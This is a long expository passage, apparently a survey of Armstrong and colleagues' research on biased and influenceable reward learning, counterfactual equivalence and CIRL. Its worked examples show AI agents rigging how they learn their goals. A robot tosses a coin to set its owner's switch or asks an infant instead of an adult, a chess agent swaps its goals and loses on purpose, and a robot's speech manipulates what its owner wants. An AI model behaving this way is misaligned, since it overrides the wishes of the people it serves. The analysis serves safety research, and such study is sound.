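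To prove that a biased process can always be relabelled in this way, Armstrong and colleagues find the last point at which two actions lead to different expected reward functions. They then choose replacement functions that all score the second action 1 higher than the first, and every other action 0. They also choose these functions so that the agent expects to score 1 if it takes the first action, judged by the functions it will then learn, and 0 if it takes the second. The agent therefore takes the first action, although every function would have given it more for the second. The child makes the same kind of choice when it prefers 9 to 1.

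In the other direction, an affine relabelling of an unbiased process is still unbiased, and Proposition 6 is supposed to rule out any sacrifice. This half of the theorem therefore has the same gap. It holds for two reward functions but can fail for more.

The half that holds in general shows only that some set of rewards would make the agent act wastefully. With its actual rewards, a biased agent may lose nothing, just as the child lost nothing before the penalty. But a designer who leaves the agent to learn its rewards may not know beforehand whether it will lose anything. Armstrong and colleagues also describe an algebraic way to turn a biased process into an unbiased one.

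### Asking the most informative question

A reader suggested, under *Reward function learning*, that an AI should request the most informative labels. The same reader thought that conservation of expected evidence answered Armstrong's worry about questions that lead to a lobotomy. The reader argued that if an AI can predict how an answer will change its estimate, it should change the estimate at once.

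The reader considered three cases. If the AI thinks it very unlikely that people want lobotomies, asking wastes a question. If it is seriously unsure, people would want it to ask before acting. If it is almost certain that they do, and is wrong, then "we have lost". The reader saw preventing such confident mistakes as the main challenge. The AI might also word its questions to change the answers, but the reader thought this was technically straightforward to prevent by making the part of the AI that tracks values obey the conservation rule.

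Armstrong equated this with his own condition that a learning process be unbiased. He argued in the post and his earlier replies that the condition is hard to meet because the agent's actions affect human feedback, which generally leaves it open to bias. He also argued that a prior and an update rule for beliefs about preferences are just another learning process, and he saw no reason to expect a good one to be free of influence.

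An agent with an unbiased process has no reason to push the answer in one direction, but obeying the conservation rule is not enough to make a process unbiased. *Reward function learning* splits the condition into two requirements: the agent's present estimate must equal its expected future estimate, and the estimate must not depend on the agent's policy. The robot with the levers can meet either requirement, but not both. If its estimate stays at 50% until it pushes a lever, the estimate doesn't depend on its policy, but a robot that plans to push "cooking" expects its estimate to rise. If it counts its own plan as evidence, the estimate jumps to 100% as soon as it decides and stays there, so the robot obeys the conservation rule even though it has chosen its own job.

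Whether the rule helps with questions depends on how the agent interprets the answers. Suppose a robot thinks its owner is equally likely to want cooking or washing. Owners answer a neutral question honestly, but if the question is leading, 80% of those who want washing also say "cook", so the robot hears "cook" 90% of the time.

If the designer tells the robot to treat the answer as an instruction, the leading question raises the expected probability of cooking from 50% to 90%. The process is biased, and a robot that finds cooking easier will ask the leading question. Armstrong had this case in mind when he warned about programming an AI to treat an answer as an endorsement.

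If the robot instead treats the answer as evidence of what the owner already wanted, and accounts for how leading its question is, "cook" raises the probability that the owner wanted it to cook only to 5/9, while "wash" lowers it to zero. Averaged over the possible answers, the probability is still 50%. The robot also learns less from the leading question than from the neutral one, so a robot looking for information would ask the neutral one. This works only if the robot has an accurate model of how its wording affects people and the owner had a wish before the robot asked.

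The reader wanted an AI that does not anticipate the manipulative effects of its questions. Such a robot would mistake the leading question for a neutral one and expect to hear "cook" half the time. It would therefore calculate that it was obeying the conservation rule, and would have no motive to lead its owner. If it happened to use the leading wording anyway, it would hear "cook" 90% of the time and be certain each time that "cook" was what the owner had wanted.

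## Influence that leaves the expected reward unchanged

A household robot expects its owner home in an hour. The owner will then set a switch on the robot to tidying or cooking, and the robot considers the two settings equally likely. Its learning process treats the first setting as final. The robot can reach the switch itself, so it tosses a coin, sets the switch accordingly and starts work an hour early.

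Like retossing a coin that has already landed, this leaves the expected reward function unchanged, but the owner's choice no longer affects the outcome. An owner who would have chosen cooking now has an even chance of having the house tidied instead.

### Why a coin toss looks as good as an answer

Armstrong's graph of the incentive to bias also explains the toss. Let p be the robot's probability that cooking is the right job. He gives no numbers for this case, so this example assumes that the right job earns 10 and the wrong one earns 0. If the robot learns nothing more, its expected reward is 10p for cooking and 10(1 − p) for tidying. The larger of these is 5 when p is ½ and rises to 10 as p moves to 0 or 1.

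These values form a V when plotted against p. Such a curve is always convex, meaning it never rises above a straight line drawn between two of its points. This is because the expected reward from any fixed plan is a straight line in p, and the curve is the highest of these lines at each value of p.

Suppose the robot finds out its job at once, without losing any reward. Its belief moves to the right-hand end of the graph with probability p and to the left-hand end with probability 1 − p. Its expected reward is therefore on the straight line that joins the two ends of the curve, which here is 10 everywhere. The gap between this line and the curve is the value of learning, which is 5 at p = ½ and only 1 at p = 0.9.

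This is the ordinary incentive to learn, and designers want an agent to have it. But the calculation ignores how the robot became certain. The coin toss makes the robot certain of each preference with the same probability as an honest answer would, so the robot values the toss and the answer equally. (A robot that thought the owner was 90% likely to prefer cooking would need a coin weighted 90 to 10 to keep the process unbiased.) Judged by what the owner would have chosen, the toss is worth only 5, because the coin matches the owner's choice half the time.

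Waiting makes the toss look better still. Suppose that the lost hour costs 1.

| What the robot does | Value by the robot's own calculation | Value by the owner's eventual choice |
|---|---|---|
| Picks a job now and leaves the switch for the owner | 5 | 5 |
| Waits for the owner, then does the job | 9 | 9 |
| Tosses a coin, sets the switch and starts work | 10 | 5 |

The robot tosses the coin to gain 1, and the owner loses 4.

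Both ends of the graph are at 10, so the robot doesn't care which job it ends up with. Setting the switch directly to cooking would be worth 10, the same as the toss. The robot gains only from certainty, which it can still get by tossing when the process is unbiased. The child gained instead from making "banker" more likely.

In *Learning and manipulating learning*, Armstrong makes a similar point about variance, which measures how spread out the possible outcomes are. An agent with an unbiased process cannot change the expectation of its reward function, but it may be able to change the variance. If cooking counts as 1 and tidying as 0, the variance is p(1 − p), which falls from ¼ to 0 whether the robot hears from its owner or tosses the coin.

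Whether the toss benefits the agent depends on the learning process. *Uninfluenceable learning agents* compares two processes for an agent that can either wait for a human to confirm its reward or randomise it. If the agent learns only from the human, the process is uninfluenceable. The household robot would be as uncertain after a toss as before, so the toss would be worth 5 and the robot would wait. If the agent learns from whichever action it takes, the process is influenceable and the toss counts as an answer.

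### Parents whose answers are unrelated

The career example proves that a process can be unbiased and still influenceable. Armstrong and colleagues give each of the four environments, BB, BD, DB and DD, a probability of ¼, so the mother's answer is independent of the father's.

The process is unbiased because each parent is equally likely to say "banker". The mother says it in BB and BD, the father says it in BB and DB, and each pair has a combined probability of ½. Asking either parent therefore gives the same expected reward function, ½R_B + ½R_D.

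The proof that the process is influenceable is by contradiction. Suppose a rule η fixed the probability of each reward function in each environment and agreed with what the child learns.

If the child asks its mother and hears "banker", BB and BD remain, and they are equally likely. The child is now certain of R_B, so

½ · P(R_B | η, BB) + ½ · P(R_B | η, BD) = 1

No probability can exceed 1, so both must equal 1. In particular, η must select R_B with certainty in BD.

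If the child asks its father and hears "doctor", BD and DD remain, again equally likely. The child is now certain of R_D, so

½ · P(R_D | η, BD) + ½ · P(R_D | η, DD) = 1

By the same reasoning, η must select R_D with certainty in BD. It cannot select both, so no such η exists.

The probabilities needn't all be ¼. *Why unriggable almost implies uninfluenceable* explains that the process is unbiased whenever BD and DB are equally likely, and influenceable as long as they are possible.

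In a comment on Armstrong's *Comparing reward learning/reward tampering formalisms* (2020), Ryan Carey guessed that the two properties correspond to the distinction between average and individual effects in the study of cause and effect. A drug that helps half of its patients and harms the other half equally has no average effect, although it affects every patient. Carey suggested that an unbiased process is like a zero average effect of the agent's decision on the reward function, and an uninfluenceable one is like a zero effect in each individual case. In the example of the child, each environment is an individual case.

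| Environment | Reward function if the child asks its mother | Reward function if it asks its father | Change in the probability of R_B from asking the father instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| BB | R_B | R_B | 0 |
| BD | R_B | R_D | −1 |
| DB | R_D | R_B | +1 |
| DD | R_D | R_D | 0 |

The changes average to zero, but in half of the environments the choice of parent decides the child's career.

An agent that looks at a coin that has already landed becomes certain of its reward function, while one that doesn't look stays at 50%. Looking changes the agent's estimate whichever way the coin landed, but the process is still uninfluenceable. The reward function that η assigns to each environment must not depend on what the agent does, but the agent's estimate may move towards that function.

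The balance between BD and DB is also fragile. Armstrong imagines that the child finds a parent's diary before it asks anyone. Suppose the diary reveals what its mother would say. If she would say "banker", the child asks her. If she would say "doctor", it asks its father, who still has an even chance of saying "banker". This raises the probability of R_B from ½ to ¾ and the child's expected reward from 5.5 to 7.75. The definition of an unbiased process covers every history, including those in which the child has read the diary, so the process was never unbiased if the child might find one. Armstrong concludes that new information will generally destroy this kind of balance unless the probabilities happen to stay equal.

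### An adult and an infant

*Reward function learning* describes a case in which one answer is clearly better than the other, unlike the example of the two parents, which gives no reason to prefer either answer. A robot can enter one room and ask an adult whether to cook or wash, or enter another and ask an infant, who answers at random. It treats the first answer it hears as final. Each of the four combinations of the adult's and infant's answers has probability ¼.

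This case is mathematically the same as that of the parents. The robot's probability starts at 50%, and asking either person moves it to 0% or 100% with equal chance, so the process is unbiased. No η fits this process, because it would have to assign two reward functions at once to any environment in which the adult and the infant disagree.

The robot will therefore ask whoever is more convenient. Suppose that cooking the pizzas is worth 1, washing off the mud is worth ½ and each working turn reduces the reward by 1/20, as before, and that visiting the adult takes two turns longer than visiting the infant. The robot calculates that it gains 0.1 by asking the infant instead of the adult. But it will then do the wrong job half the time, so the average reward from the work, judged by the adult's wishes, falls from ¾ to ⅜, a loss of 0.375. When Armstrong and colleagues trained agents on their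 grid with parents whose answers were unrelated, the agents that learned from whichever parent they asked first also went to the closer one.

The balance is also lost here if the robot learns that the adult would say "cook". If its estimate stays at 50%, it can predict that asking the adult would raise it to 100%. If its estimate moves to 100% immediately, it can predict that asking the infant would lower it on average, since the infant may say "wash". Neither estimate equals the expected future estimate under both plans.

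The problem disappears if η selects the job the adult would name, whoever the robot asks first. The infant's answer then carries no information about the reward, and the robot asks the adult.

### Reversing a goal before a game

An agent can also gain from influence when it would have learnt its reward function early enough anyway. Armstrong and colleagues describe an agent about to play chess, with its side decided by a coin toss. If the coin lands heads, the agent plays white and gets a reward of 1 if white wins and 0 otherwise. If it lands tails, the agent plays black and gets 0 if white wins and 1 otherwise. Before the toss, the agent can swap the two reward functions but not the sides. When playing white, it would then be rewarded if white failed to win, and when playing black, it would be rewarded if white won.

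The swap doesn't bias the process, because the agent has a ½ chance of ending up with the reward function for a white win either way. Without the swap this happens if the coin lands heads, and with the swap it happens if the coin lands tails. The two reward functions always add up to 1, so the expected reward function gives ½ to every possible game, whatever the agent does.

But losing a chess game on purpose is much easier than winning one. If the opponent is equally strong and there are no draws, the agent expects to score ½ without the swap. With the swap, it can score close to 1 by blundering away its pieces against an opponent who is trying to win. It then scores close to 0 by the goal it would have had without the swap. The result about sacrificing reward with certainty does not rule this out, because a lost game always scores 1 under one of the two reward functions.

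The household robot tossed a coin to become certain of its reward function sooner. The chess agent knows its reward function before its first move whether or not it makes the swap, so the gap in the value graph doesn't explain why it swaps. It gains by changing which goal goes with which side of the board, and the average doesn't include that pairing.

Rohin Shah, who summarised the 2020 paper for the Alignment Newsletter, describes a similar manoeuvre with people. A student, Sandra, has to learn a project's deadline from her teacher, Trisha. Without knowing which projects are hard, Sandra could manipulate Trisha into giving early deadlines for easy projects and late ones for hard projects, while keeping the overall mix of deadlines the same. Suppose half the projects are hard, half the deadlines are early, and Sandra fails only when a hard project has an early deadline. She succeeds three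 times in four if difficulty and deadline are unrelated, and every time if she gets Trisha to match them.

Sandra avoids bias because she does not yet know whether her project is hard. If she already knew that it was hard and could still obtain a later deadline, she would be changing the expected deadline from that point on, which is bias. For the same reason, the chess agent must make its swap before the coin lands.

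Shah thought that Sandra's manoeuvre would probably count as uninfluenceable too, depending on how one formalised it, but the 2020 definition appears to exclude it. In an environment where the project is easy and Trisha, left alone, would set a late deadline, η would have to select the late deadline to match what Sandra learns if she leaves Trisha alone, and the early one to match what she learns after the manipulation. This is the same contradiction as in BD.

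### Facts and values mixed together

An early post, *Value learning ultrasophisticated cake or death*, reaches the idea of pairing in a different way. An AI has one attempt to provide either cake or death, and thinks each is equally likely to be the right choice. One task is certain to succeed and the other succeeds 10% of the time, but the AI doesn't know which is which. If it learns nothing more, it picks a task and expects a score of (1 + 0.1)/4 = 0.275.

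The AI then overhears someone it trusts say that the right task is the hard one. Cake and death are still equally likely to be right, so its estimate of its values does not change. But it can no longer score above 0.1, even if it learns everything else. The post concludes that the AI would have preferred to avoid, manipulate or murder the speaker, and that a rule that only keeps the expected values steady does not prevent this.

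A commenter objected that conservation of expected evidence already rules out such a preference. This is correct for an ordinary Bayesian agent. If the agent thought it equally likely to hear "the hard task" or "the easy task", it would expect a reward of 0.05 after hearing the first and 0.5 after hearing the second. The average is again 0.275, so it would have no reason to avoid listening. If it knew in advance that a trustworthy speaker would say "the hard task", it would already believe that its task was the hard one.

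The reply was that an AI whose values change with what it hears need not follow the conservation rule. For example, someone might know that their mother would forbid them a cookie if they asked, but not think eating it is wrong until she has said so, so they eat it without asking. The designer has to build the rule into how the AI updates its values, and a rule that covers each value separately still does not cover statements that mix values with facts.

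The post proposes extending the rule to those mixed statements. Any combination of claims about which values are correct and facts that the agent's actions do not affect must have the same expected probability whatever the agent does. The chess agent would violate this rule, because the statement "either the coin lands heads and the goal is a white win, or it lands tails and the goal is a black win" has probability 1 if the agent does nothing and 0 if it makes the swap. The child with unrelated parents would also violate it, since the chance that its career matches what its mother would have said is 1 if it asks her and ½ if it asks its father.

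The post describes the extended rule as probably sufficient, but warns that the simpler rule once seemed sufficient too. *Uninfluenceable learning agents* later describes an uninfluenceable process in almost the same terms, as one that is unbiased "in all background info about the universe".

### Whether the person changes

Most of these cases involve no change in anyone's preferences. The owner of the household robot still wants whatever they would have wanted, and the robot only stops their choice from counting. The child and the robot with two rooms each choose whom to ask, but the people's answers are already settled. In the chess case, there is nobody whose preferences could change, and the agent alters only the rule that gives it a goal.

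Shah's newsletter has another example in which only the evidence changes, not the person's preferences. Alice prefers apples to bananas, and a robot infers what she likes from what she eats. The robot finds apples easier to grasp, so it biases the inference by throwing away the bananas. It then sees her eat an apple and concludes that she likes apples. An unbiased robot would throw away one of the two fruits at random. If it began with a 50% estimate that she prefers apples, its expected estimate would stay at 50%, but half the time it would wrongly conclude that she prefers bananas.

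Sandra does change Trisha, because Trisha makes decisions about deadlines that she would not otherwise have made. Jessica Taylor's example of an AI that forces a human to answer at random is harder to classify, because the AI changes the person's answers but may not change their preferences.

The formal model treats all these cases alike, because a learning process records only which reward function follows from which history. *Reward function learning the value function* mainly distinguishes an agent that looks up what is right on a read-only list from one that uses a list it can also write on or asks its programmer. It groups the last two together, although only the conversation with the programmer may change a person.

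The difference matters when measuring how much harm the influence has done. Suppose the household robot leaves its switch alone and phones its owner to press for an immediate decision. The owner is equally likely to say "tidy" or "cook", and their answer is unrelated to what they would have chosen an hour later. In the model, the call is identical to the coin toss, and the robot's work is again worth 5 when judged by the choice the owner would have made later. But the owner may come to want what they said on the phone, and the same work is worth 10 when judged by that wish.

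## When unbiased learning is equivalent to learning a fact

Armstrong and colleagues prove that one can reinterpret every unbiased process as learning a fact, although the fact may be strange. For example, the household robot that tosses a coin never finds out what its owner would have said, so its observations are consistent with the coin always matching the owner's answer. The toss would then reveal a fact about the owner.

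### The theorem

Theorem 4 in the 2020 paper starts with a learning process ρ that is unbiased for a prior ξ over a set of environments M. There is then another process ρ′, and another set M′ with its own prior ξ′, such that:

- every observation has the same probability under both priors, after any history and action: P(o | hₘa, ξ′) = P(o | hₘa, ξ);
- ρ′ has the same expected reward function as ρ after every complete history;
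- ρ′ is uninfluenceable, given ξ′.

A policy's value depends only on the probabilities of histories and on the expected reward functions, so each policy has the same value under ρ and ρ′. An agent that maximises value therefore behaves the same way under either process. But the theorem doesn't imply that ρ itself is uninfluenceable, and ρ′ may use reward functions that ρ never selects.

M′ can always be the set of all deterministic environments, in which each sequence of actions leads to one definite sequence of observations. This set is usually large. With two actions, two observations and two turns, there are 16 complete histories but 64 deterministic environments. One can choose a reward function for each of the 64 environments, and these choices only have to reproduce 16 averages. No choice would work if two policies led to different expected reward functions, but the theorem shows that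 a suitable choice exists in every other case.

### Adding up the steps

The construction begins with e(h₀), the expected reward function before the agent has done anything. Suppose that after history h the agent takes action a and observes o. Its expected reward function changes by the step

τ(hao) = e(hao) − e(h)

In an unbiased process, the expected reward function is a martingale, so its possible changes after a given history and action average to zero.

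A deterministic environment μ settles what the agent would observe under every sequence of actions, including all those it never tries. The new rule η′ adds up the steps from all of them:

η′(μ) = e(h₀) + Σ τ(the history that μ produces)

The sum has one term for each possible sequence of actions from one to n turns long. Under the new prior ξ′, the latest observations after different action sequences are independent, and each has the same probability as under ξ. The steps on paths the agent didn't take average to zero whatever it observes on its own path, so only e(h₀) and the steps along the actual history remain, and these add up to e(h).

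The example of the child whose parents give unrelated answers can serve as a check. The child's expected reward function starts at ½R_B + ½R_D. Hearing "banker" from either parent adds ½(R_B − R_D), and hearing "doctor" subtracts the same amount. Each environment has two steps to add, one for each parent the child could ask.

| Environment | Step for the mother | Step for the father | New reward function | Score in the one-turn example |
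|---|---|---|---|---|
| BB | +½(R_B − R_D) | +½(R_B − R_D) | 3/2 R_B − ½R_D | 14.5 |
| BD | +½(R_B − R_D) | −½(R_B − R_D) | ½R_B + ½R_D | 5.5 |
| DB | −½(R_B − R_D) | +½(R_B − R_D) | ½R_B + ½R_D | 5.5 |
| DD | −½(R_B − R_D) | −½(R_B − R_D) | 3/2 R_D − ½R_B | −3.5 |

If the mother says "banker", BB and BD are equally likely. Their new reward functions average to R_B, and their scores average to 10. If she says "doctor", the new reward functions for DB and DD average to R_D, and their scores average to 1. The father's answers give the same results.

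The earlier proof that no η fits this case relied on probabilities being at most 1. The construction avoids this limit because a reward function can contain R_B with a weight of 3/2. A child that hears "banker" is now undecided between two mixtures whose average is R_B, rather than certain of R_B.

Armstrong and colleagues give a second solution that works equally well. The reward is 2R_B in BB, 2R_D in DD and zero in the other two environments, where the parents disagree and so nothing the child does affects its reward.

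Both solutions are hard to interpret as facts about what anyone wants. In BB, both parents would say "banker", but the mixture also penalizes succeeding as a doctor, which neither parent asked for. In *Learning and manipulating learning*, Armstrong calls being unbiased a syntactic condition and being uninfluenceable a semantic one. By the theorem, any process that satisfies the algebraic condition has a meaning, but it may not be the one the designer intended.

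The construction also doesn't depend on how the parents' answers are related, because it uses only the probabilities of observations and the expected reward functions. Both quantities are the same whether the parents always agree or their answers are unrelated. If the parents always agree, the construction returns the same four environments and odd mixtures, even though the original process was already uninfluenceable with plain R_B and R_D.

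### Environments that cannot exist

The theorem sometimes requires environments the designer knows are impossible. In a variant by Armstrong and colleagues, both parents write down their answers before the child chooses whom to ask. The child then sees both answers, but only the chosen parent's answer counts.

The child can tell from the notes exactly which of the four environments it is in. If the notes give "banker" for the mother and "doctor" for the father, the environment is BD. The child's reward function there is R_B if it asked its mother and R_D if it asked its father, so no single reward function for BD, mixed or not, can match both.

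Armstrong and colleagues solve this by adding twelve impossible environments, in which the child's choice changes what its parents have already written. In one of them, the notes read "banker" and "doctor" if the child asks its mother, but both read "banker" if it asks its father. Each of the sixteen environments has a probability of 1/16. The impossible environments offset each other, so the child still sees each pair of notes a quarter of the time, whichever parent it asks. But any pair of notes now leaves four environments possible instead of one, and the reward functions of those four average to the right one.

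The process now counts as learning a fact only if the child believes that its choice might rewrite a piece of paper. Holtman, commenting on the paper, worried about priors that rule out an influence the agent really has. This prior does that by assuming an influence that doesn't exist.

### The ghost

Armstrong later found a way to keep the ordinary reward functions and change only the story about the parents. In *Why unriggable almost implies uninfluenceable*, a ghost has an opinion about the child's career. After the child decides which parent to ask, the ghost possesses that parent and answers with its own opinion.

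There are now two environments. The ghost wants a banker in the first and a doctor in the second. Armstrong sets the probability that the ghost wants a banker to P(BB) + P(BD), so the mother says "banker" as often as before. The father also says "banker" as often as before, because BD and DB are equally likely in an unbiased process. All four histories keep their probabilities, and η can assign R_B to the first environment and R_D to the second.

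Armstrong's post uses the ghost only for the parents, but the method extends to any process in which no policy changes the expected probability of any reward function. Imagine a ghost that picks the reward function R at the start, using the agent's initial probabilities. After each history h and action a, it then produces observation o with probability

P(o | ha, R) = P(o | ha) · P(R | hao) / P(R | h)

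If the ghost has picked R, an observation that would double the agent's confidence in R becomes twice as likely. Averaged over the ghost's possible choices, every observation keeps its original probability. By Bayes' rule, the agent's beliefs about the ghost's choice always match the beliefs the original process would have produced. An agent with such a process cannot tell from its own history that there is no ghost.

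### What extra information does

The two stories differ if the child can learn something before it asks. When the parents' answers are unrelated, reading one parent's diary will usually upset the balance between BD and DB that keeps the process unbiased. Reading the ghost's diary would preserve that balance. If the child reads "banker" there, it expects to hear "banker" from both parents, so it still gains nothing by choosing which one to ask. The parents' answers have a common cause, so new information about that cause changes the child's expectations of both equally. The same would be true if the parents had agreed on a career beforehand.

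Armstrong concludes that a process is uninfluenceable if it is unbiased and stays unbiased whatever true information the agent receives. If the agent learned exactly which deterministic environment it was in, such a process would still be unbiased, so every policy would lead to the same expected reward function in that environment. That function depends only on the environment, so it can serve as η. In BD, asking different parents leads to different reward functions, so a child that knew it was in BD could choose between them by choosing which parent to ask.

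He had looked for a condition of this kind in *Reward function learning*, which he described as "unbiased given any extra information". He found it hard to express in the model he was using, and defined uninfluenceable processes through deterministic environments instead.

The equivalence in Theorem 4 also no longer holds if the child has access to a diary. Suppose the child reads that its mother would say "doctor". Under the original process, it then asks its father, which is worth 5.5 instead of 1. Under the process with mixed rewards, only DB and DD remain possible. Their scores are 5.5 and −3.5, which average to 1, so the child expects 1 whichever parent it asks.

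This instability does not make an influenceable process safe, since the agent ends up with a reason to push for one answer. It could help a designer detect such a process by checking for bias after each fact the agent might discover. But the designer would need to know how the world would have responded to actions the agent didn't take.

### Comparing notes

Armstrong (2018), in *Counterfactual equivalence for POMDPs, and underlying deterministic environments*, explains why an agent cannot get this knowledge from its own history. He calls two models equivalent if a single agent could never tell them apart from what it does and sees. They are counterfactually equivalent if even several agents could not tell them apart by comparing their histories in a shared world, where every chance event turns out the same way for all the agents.

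His example has two actions, each with two equally likely outcomes. In one model, the outcomes of the two actions are independent. In another, a hidden starting state fixes both. An agent that can act only once faces the same probabilities in both models. But if two agents in the same world take different actions, they can see any of four combinations of outcomes in the first model and only two in the second. *Counterfactuals on POMDP* applies this to a single agent considering what would have happened if it had taken the other action. Given the outcome of the action it took, the probability of a particular outcome for the other action can be ½ in the first model and 0 in the second.

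The unrelated parents and the ghost differ in the same way. When the father has said "doctor", the probability that the mother would have said "banker" is ½ if the parents are unrelated and 0 if there is a ghost. Two siblings could test for the ghost by asking one parent each, and different answers would rule it out.

Armstrong's earlier definition of "uninfluenceable" allowed a designer to replace a model only with a counterfactually equivalent one. In *Uninfluenceable agents*, he applies this to the agent that can wait for a human or randomise its reward. If a hidden state fixed both the human's answer and the random result, randomising would be a way of learning what the human wants. But this model is not counterfactually equivalent to one where the answer and the result are unrelated, so the process remains influenceable. The 2020 definition gives the same protection if the designer lists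 the environments correctly. Theorem 4 removes this protection because it allows the environments and the prior to change.

Armstrong also shows that one can move all the randomness in a model into its starting state without changing what would have happened under other actions. There may be several ways to do this, but he proves that the same processes learn only about the starting state in every resulting model. So once a designer has settled what would have happened under each action, the choice among these models does not affect which processes qualify.

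### The chess game again

Armstrong and colleagues do not apply their theorem to the chess agent, which swaps its two possible goals before the coin toss and then loses on purpose. But one can rework that case by adding a hidden variable similar to the ghost. Suppose someone has already decided, with equal probability, whether white should win or should fail to win. How the coin lands then depends on both this decision and the agent's action.

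| Hidden decision | If the agent leaves its goals alone | If the agent swaps them |
|---|---|---|
| White should win | Heads, agent plays white | Tails, agent plays black |
| White should fail to win | Tails, agent plays black | Heads, agent plays white |

The coin still lands heads half the time whatever the agent does, and each history leads to the same reward function as in the original game. But the reward function now depends only on the hidden decision, so the process is uninfluenceable.

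The agent's calculation hasn't changed, so it still swaps its goals and blunders away its pieces. This would be sensible if someone had decided that white should win, because the swap would put the agent on the black side, where it could easily bring about a white win. But in the original game, the designer wanted the agent to try to win with whichever side it was given, and the same moves defeat that purpose. An uninfluenceable process would produce the same behaviour, but that is no evidence that the behaviour is acceptable.

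Whether the agent has manipulated its goal depends on how the coin works. An ordinary coin doesn't respond to a hidden decision or to the agent's swap, so the original description is correct. Playing more games wouldn't help the agent tell an ordinary coin from one linked to the hidden decision, because it would see heads half the time with either. Two agents could tell by sharing a single toss, if only one of them swapped its goals. They would see the same face on an ordinary coin and opposite faces on a linked one.

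## What the cooperative game between human and robot leaves out

Before the agent's first move in the reworked chess game, somebody had already decided what white should do. Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), the standard model of a robot that helps a person, similarly assumes that the person's wishes are settled before the robot acts. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) defines CIRL as a game in which a human and a robot receive the same payoff, but only the human knows what earns it.

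The cooperative game was meant to correct two flaws in ordinary inverse reinforcement learning. A robot that watches someone get coffee every morning and adopts the reward function it infers will try to get coffee for itself, when it should help the person get coffee. The older method also assumes that people act efficiently, as if nobody were learning from them, but someone teaching a robot may explain each step and show it where the spare coffee is.

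### The parts of the game

| Part | Meaning | Example with a household robot |
|---|---|---|
| S | The possible states of the world, which both players see | What is cooked, what is clean, where everyone is |
| Aᴴ and Aᴿ | The actions open to the human and to the robot | Speaking, cooking, washing |
| T | The probability of each next state, given the present state and both actions | Whether the pizza burns |
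| Θ | The possible reward parameters θ, of which only the human sees the real one | "Cook" or "wash" |
| R | The reward for one turn, given the state, both actions and θ | 1 for a cooked pizza if θ is "cook" |
| P₀ | The probability of each starting state and θ, which both players know | An even chance of "cook" and "wash" |
| γ | A discount factor from 0 to 1, which sets how much later rewards count | |

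The starting state and θ are drawn from P₀, and only the human sees θ. On every turn, both players observe the state, act simultaneously and then see each other's action. Both receive the same reward, R, but the robot doesn't observe the amount, so it has to infer θ from the human's behaviour.

The shared payoff gives the human a reason to teach the robot. In an example from the 2016 paper, a person makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple, while a robot watches. The robot then makes either 50 of each or 90 of one kind. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple is worth 1 − θ. If θ is 0.49, two staples are worth 1.02 and one of each is worth 1, so a person working alone would make two staples. But a robot that expects people to work as if alone would then make 90 staples, worth 45.9. If the person makes one of each, the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50. The person thus gives up 0.02 on their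 own items and gains 4.1 on the robot's. Under the best pair of policies, the person makes one of each whenever θ lies between 41/92 and 51/92.

### Why the robot cannot bias what it learns

Chance picks θ before anyone acts, and T produces only the next state of the world. Nothing either player does can change θ. For a given human policy πᴴ, the value of the robot's policy πᴿ is

V(πᴿ) = Σ_θ P₀(θ) · E[total reward under θ, given πᴴ, πᴿ and θ]

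The robot's policy affects how much reward each θ yields, but not how much weight each θ gets. The value takes this form in an uninfluenceable process. The environment includes θ, and the rule η returns it.

The robot therefore gains nothing by forcing its owner's answer or tossing a coin, since neither is evidence about θ. Rohin Shah made the general argument in an exchange that Armstrong quotes in *Reward functions and updating assumptions can hide a multitude of sins* (2020). A CIRL game always contains a true reward function, so the best policy must obey conservation of expected evidence and cannot rig the learning.

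CIRL also cannot describe a robot that changes what somebody wants, because its θ is constant. Bias and influence without bias both need a reward function that depends on the agent's actions. Suppose a remark by the robot turns an owner who wanted dinner into one who is equally likely to want dinner or clean floors. The game cannot represent this change, so a robot built on the model would have to treat whatever the owner did next as evidence about the same fixed θ.

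### A manipulative first action

Armstrong's *Biased reward-learning in CIRL* (2018) objects to the assumptions that the human knows θ and is rational apart from a specific kind of random error. To make the objection precise, he adds an opening turn in which the reward is zero and neither player's action affects the next state. The robot also has no private information to pass on, so its first action shouldn't matter.

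But one of the robot's possible first actions, a′, is manipulative. It could be a trick, a drug, brain surgery or effective propaganda. If the robot takes it, the human follows the policy that is best for another parameter, θ′. Otherwise the human follows the policy that is best for θ. Let I′ be 1 if the robot took a′ and 0 if it did not. The human's compound policy is then

π = I′ · π(θ′) + (1 − I′) · π(θ)

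For the household robot, a′ might be a speech about the state of the floors. The owner wants dinner, but after hearing the speech, they behave exactly like someone who wants the floors washed.

CIRL permits this policy because the human may respond to anything that has happened so far, but a rational player with a constant θ would not follow it. Armstrong supposes that the robot knows its owner well enough to predict π but knows neither θ nor θ′, and must then decide what the owner wants.

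### Treating the human as partly irrational

The robot could conclude that the owner wants dinner and that the speech clouds their judgement. That conclusion divides the owner's policy π into a reward function and a planner, the rule that turns a reward function into behaviour. Mindermann and Armstrong prove that behaviour alone cannot justify one division over the others. For every policy and every reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that policy, such as the planner that produces the policy whatever reward function it receives.

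The owner may therefore want dinner and be fooled by the speech. They may equally want clean floors and ask for dinner by mistake until the speech corrects them. Or they may want nothing and behave this way regardless. The robot has no safe compromise. Mindermann and Armstrong apply a theorem by Tom Everitt and others showing that for every policy, there is some reward function under which that policy loses at least half as much as the worst policy could lose.

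Looking for the simplest explanation of a person's behaviour favours bad answers. Mindermann and Armstrong measure the complexity of a planner and reward function by the length of the shortest program that describes them. The program for the simplest pair that fits the person needs only a short addition to compute the person's policy, and another to turn that policy into a trivial pair. In the trivial pair, the reward function gives 1 for whatever the person does and 0 for anything else, and the planner chooses the action with the highest immediate reward. This pair is therefore almost as simple as the simplest pair that fits.

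A pair that people would find reasonable has to contain much more, such as how far the last digits of someone's social security number shift what they will pay for chocolate, and why the effect is weaker for wine. In his 2016 post on CIRL, Armstrong imagined a robot concluding that the hypothalamus is the human and the rest of the brain is complicated noise.

People do judge each other's irrationality, and often agree. Mindermann and Armstrong infer that people share assumptions that don't come from observing behaviour, and call these normative assumptions. A designer might supply one by telling the robot that the speech is manipulative. Armstrong answers that if a robot could classify all its manipulative actions, there would have been no problem to begin with. Listing only some of them, such as drugs and threats, would still prevent some harm, but persuasion would be hard to list.

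### Treating the human as having a compound reward

The robot could instead accept the owner's behaviour as rational in both cases. The owner would then be maximising a compound reward function, which rewards washing after the speech and cooking without it:

I′ · R(θ′) + (1 − I′) · R(θ)

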